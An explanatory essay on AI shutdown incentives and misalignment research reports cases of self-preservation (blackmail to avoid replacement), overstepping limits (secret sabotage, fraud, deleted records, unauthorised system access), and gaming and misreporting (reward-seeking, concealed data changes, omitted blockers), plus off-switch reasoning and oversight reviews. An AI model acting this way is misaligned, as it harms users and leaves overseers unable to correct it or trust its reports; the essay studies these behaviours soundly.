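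An off switch does not protect a machine's user if a faulty machine can reach its goal by a route on which she cannot use the switch, because the machine will take that route. The programmers could offer a large reward for shutting down, but then the working machines would shut down too, and the user would get nothing from any of them. They could instead make the reward exactly equal to what the machine expects from carrying on. The machine would then be indifferent between shutting down and continuing, so even a slight advantage in disabling the switch, such as being able to reuse the switch's parts, would be enough to make it do so.

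Carey concludes that the theorems of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues are "no substitute for a working shutdown button". Carey argues that making a machine also uncertain about its own programming would not be enough, because it would have to be uncertain about everything that could possibly matter, and nobody can carry out the calculations this would require. It is more realistic to rely on one small part of the program that engineers have checked. The example shows that such a failure is possible, not that it is likely. But a shutdown switch is meant for when everything else has gone wrong, and that is when a switch that depends on the machine having the right beliefs is least reliable.

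### Models that learn they will be replaced

Researchers have to test today's language models to find out what they will do. These models do not choose actions by adding up values from a list that a programmer wrote, so researchers cannot predict their behavior from the game or Carey's example.

The best-known early test is Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, placed models from across the industry in fictional firms that planned to replace them, and some resorted to blackmail. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) quotes the reasoning of a model whose task was to serve American interests. The model had found evidence of an affair in the emails of Kyle, the man about to shut it down. It wrote that "being decommissioned would permanently end that capability", and decided to use the affair as leverage. This reasoning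 matches Russell's argument that a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off.

Kutasov and colleagues doubt that such reasoning was the main cause. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, even though being shut down would have defeated its goal equally under any name. They think the model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories tend to. Nearly all its safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, which had not taught it how to act when working by itself with access to a company's email.

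These results are now mainly of historical interest. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with newer methods, never misbehaved on the same tests. But Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found other kinds of misconduct in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, which ran new scenarios with 14 models from six developers. Some models secretly changed code, helped a user to commit fraud, mislabelled transcripts to influence how others would use them, or coached people to disclose confidential information.

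In the scenario about changing code, the model is the main research agent on a fictional project at an AI company. It has objected to an experiment that would remove another model's ability to say it withdraws consent, but the project's leader has overruled it and scheduled the experiment. Lynch and colleagues ran the scenario 20 times with each of 12 models. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of its 20 runs, secretly in 11 of them. In one run it replaced the data the experiment depended on with zeros, then reported that everything had gone well.

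Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs. Open interference was much more common. In 5 to 13 of their 20 runs, nine models besides Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped or altered the work without permission but told the team. Their principal could therefore reverse what they had done.

Gemini left the zeros out of its summary and admitted to them only when the project leader asked whether the run had used the approved data and whether the summary omitted any local changes. It then said that her questions had left it "no room to lie by omission". The signed monthly statement would put the shop manager in the same position.

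In another scenario, the failure was too much obedience. A founder who was closing his company asked GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, to send investors a notice of how much money they would share. The company's files showed a $35,000 payment to his personal account, and a lawyer's instruction not to send the notice until she had approved the figure. In one run the model sent the notice, wrote a reply to a doubtful investor that left out the payment, and deleted the record of it. It refused only when the founder asked it to rewrite the board's minutes. In another run it warned the investors without telling him, though he had told it to stop taking actions.

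None of these models seems to have been trying to stay in service. Gemini was protecting a different model from an experiment, and GPT-5.5 had nothing obvious to gain from either the fraud or the warning. An AI system's "own interests" have to mean whatever aims and habits it acquired in training. In these cases, a threat of shutdown would have done little to deter the models.

### Does training teach models to please the grader?

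Models learn many of their habits through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model may learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever the grader rewards. These two kinds of model behave the same way where the grader rewards what the developers want, just as an honest employee behaves like one who is afraid of being caught.

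Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to test whether a model cares more about its grader or about the company's leaders. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and leaders who insist on honesty. The other copy's documents described a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished at all costs. If each copy then behaves as its own grader prefers, the model cares more about the grader than about the leaders.

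The documents have to include both sets of preferences, because a model that learned only that the grader likes double quotation marks in code might start using them on the assumption that users liked them too. Højmark and colleagues also tried the method on three models, each trained to please a different target: a grader, users or company leaders. The method usually identified the right target, though on three of the four tests the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader.

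They then applied the method to OpenAI's o3, using versions saved at four stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it will not use a certain editing tool, but it can't finish its task without the tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Stage of training | Believed the grader rewards finishing the task | Believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
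|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended much more on what it believed about the grader than the early version's did. When it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its promise more often than the early version. A developer who graded honesty and looked only at the results would have thought that the model was improving.

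A test about falsifying reports to a regulator gave a similar result, as did tests of harmless matters of style, such as which quotation marks to use. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, whether the other side was its users, OpenAI's leaders or an invented European law. When the documents set two of those three against each other instead, the model's behaviour changed much less during training. This suggests that it had not just become better at absorbing documents or more obedient to authority in general.

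The rise was clear on some tests and doubtful on others, and Højmark and colleagues can't rule out that something in the wording of the documents favoured the grader. The released o3 had also received safety training, which these versions lacked. But Højmark and colleagues found the same tendency in two models that other researchers had deliberately trained to cheat on coding tests. For one, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for its ordinary version. For the other, it was 15 points, compared with 2.

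The design resembles the telephone fundraiser experiment, but Højmark and colleagues had better control because they could give two copies of the same agent opposite beliefs. The late version of o3 behaved like the callers who were honest only when they expected someone to check. Retraining such a model may not help much, because penalising each fault the grader finds may mainly teach the model which faults the grader can detect.

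A model that has learned to earn high scores might also learn to report its work as favourably as possible. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models scored about the same as their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this under the heading "Blocker Deception".

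Whether or not "deception" is the right word, a user who reads a report that mentions no obstacles can't tell if the model met none or left them out. Suppose a user asks for a summary of twelve monthly sales files and the file for May is missing. A summary based on the other eleven looks much like a complete one, and she will discover the gap only if she happens to check May. OpenAI substantially reduced these omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, without having to change the models' motives. Adding instructions takes little effort, but people who use the models elsewhere have to think of them for themselves.

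### Staged tests and ordinary use

Nearly all this evidence comes from invented situations, which may show little about ordinary use. In the blackmail exercise, for example, the model learns both that it is about to be replaced and that the man responsible is having an affair, a combination few real employees would encounter. Lynch and colleagues searched for scenarios that would produce misconduct and adjusted them to particular models, so they warn against using their figures to rank models. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying that the point of the exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers". When Anthropic published the exercise in 2025, it had seen no such behaviour in real use.

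These are good reasons not to read the percentages as forecasts. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 55% of its runs. At that rate, if a comparable situation arose in one real task in a million, the model would sabotage about one task in two million. A model that carried out a billion tasks a year would still sabotage about 550 of them. The tests can show that a model is capable of such conduct and what triggers it, but they don't measure how often such situations arise in real work.

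Staged tests can also make models look better than they are, because models often suspect they are being tested and may then behave differently.

Lynch and colleagues describe a real incident in which an autonomous agent submitted a change to a widely used software library. When the library's volunteer maintainer rejected it, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him reverse his decision. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four real cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computer systems. In all four, the models were taking a test of hacking skills and had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet.

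Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and reviewed the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. It found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious, which is reassuring about that kind of accident. But the first stage selected only for internet access, so the search could not measure how often models had misled a user or skipped part of a task without saying so. Most of the transcripts searched also came from Anthropic's own testing and training rather than from ordinary customers.

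### What outside examiners could conclude

Developers run most of these tests on their own models, so the public relies on developers for the results, much as the shop owner relies on her manager's accounts. An outside examiner can help, but only as far as the developer gives it access.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. According to the report, the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, the misconduct Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do great harm, and Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe misconduct that occurs across many situations. The report also lists ways it could be wrong. For instance, the models might have stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes, or their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow larger.

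Three researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed that the risk was probably low as of July 2026, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

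Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and did not test the models or inspect the company's records. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But when a company can veto a review, readers of a favourable one cannot be sure that an unfavourable one would have been published. The reviewers began their work before Anthropic announced closer access for outside evaluators, and they expect different terms in future.

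If a model is safe because it can't do much harm, its developers can be wrong about its motives and still be able to switch it off. Similarly, a four-year-old who resents his parents is no great danger to them. This kind of safety weakens as models become more capable, and the review gives little reason for confidence that anything else would replace it.

### Training that aims at motives

The most direct way for developers to use their power to retrain a model is to train it to care about the right things, so that its behavior doesn't depend on who is checking. Kutasov and colleagues tried this on Claude Sonnet 4, an older model that had misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across three tests that gave it the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime.

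Researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a temptation to misbehave and did not give in. This reduced misconduct only to 15%, even though the examples closely resembled the tests. They then produced new examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values and explained why it would not misbehave. Training on these reduced misconduct to about 3%, and nearly tripling the amount of this material reduced it to about 1%.

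A different kind of training brought the rate down to the same level with about a twenty-eighth as much text. In these examples, the user rather than the AI faces an ethical dilemma, and the AI gives advice. The advice followed Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how it wants Claude to behave and why. The result depended on the quality of the advice. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate was 19%.

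The model trained on advice also did best on a broader set of checks that did not resemble its training. This is stronger evidence of a change in motives than a low score on the original tests. A model trained on near copies of a test may learn only to pass it, which leaves the problem unsolved and harder for developers to detect. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained by the newer methods.

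Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories in which an AI behaves well. Few of the stories involved blackmail, and many were about ordinary difficult conversations, but training on both the documents and the stories reduced the rate of blackmail in one experiment from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning, at least when that training was about avoiding harm.

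After the training on advice, the model again considered using Kyle's affair to save itself. This time it wrote that the company had decided to replace it through a legitimate process, and that disagreeing with the decision did not entitle it to blackmail anyone. It sounds more like one of DiIulio's principled public servants than a worker who has calculated the risk of dismissal. However, a model's written reasoning is not always a reliable account of why it acts, so the fall in misconduct is better evidence than what the model wrote.

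Kutasov and colleagues say they do not fully understand why documents work better than chats, or know whether the methods will work on much more capable models. Their tests cover a limited set of temptations, and they can't rule out that Claude would still do serious harm when faced with others. They also found that even Claude Opus 4.5 gives somewhat different answers when asked what it thinks and what Claude thinks, which suggests that the character they trained is not quite the whole model.

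They do not believe this training would stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewarded cheating. A developer might teach a model good values in one part of its training but give high scores in another for work that only looks finished. That developer would be in much the same position as Wells Fargo, which told its staff to put customers first but judged them by how many accounts they opened.
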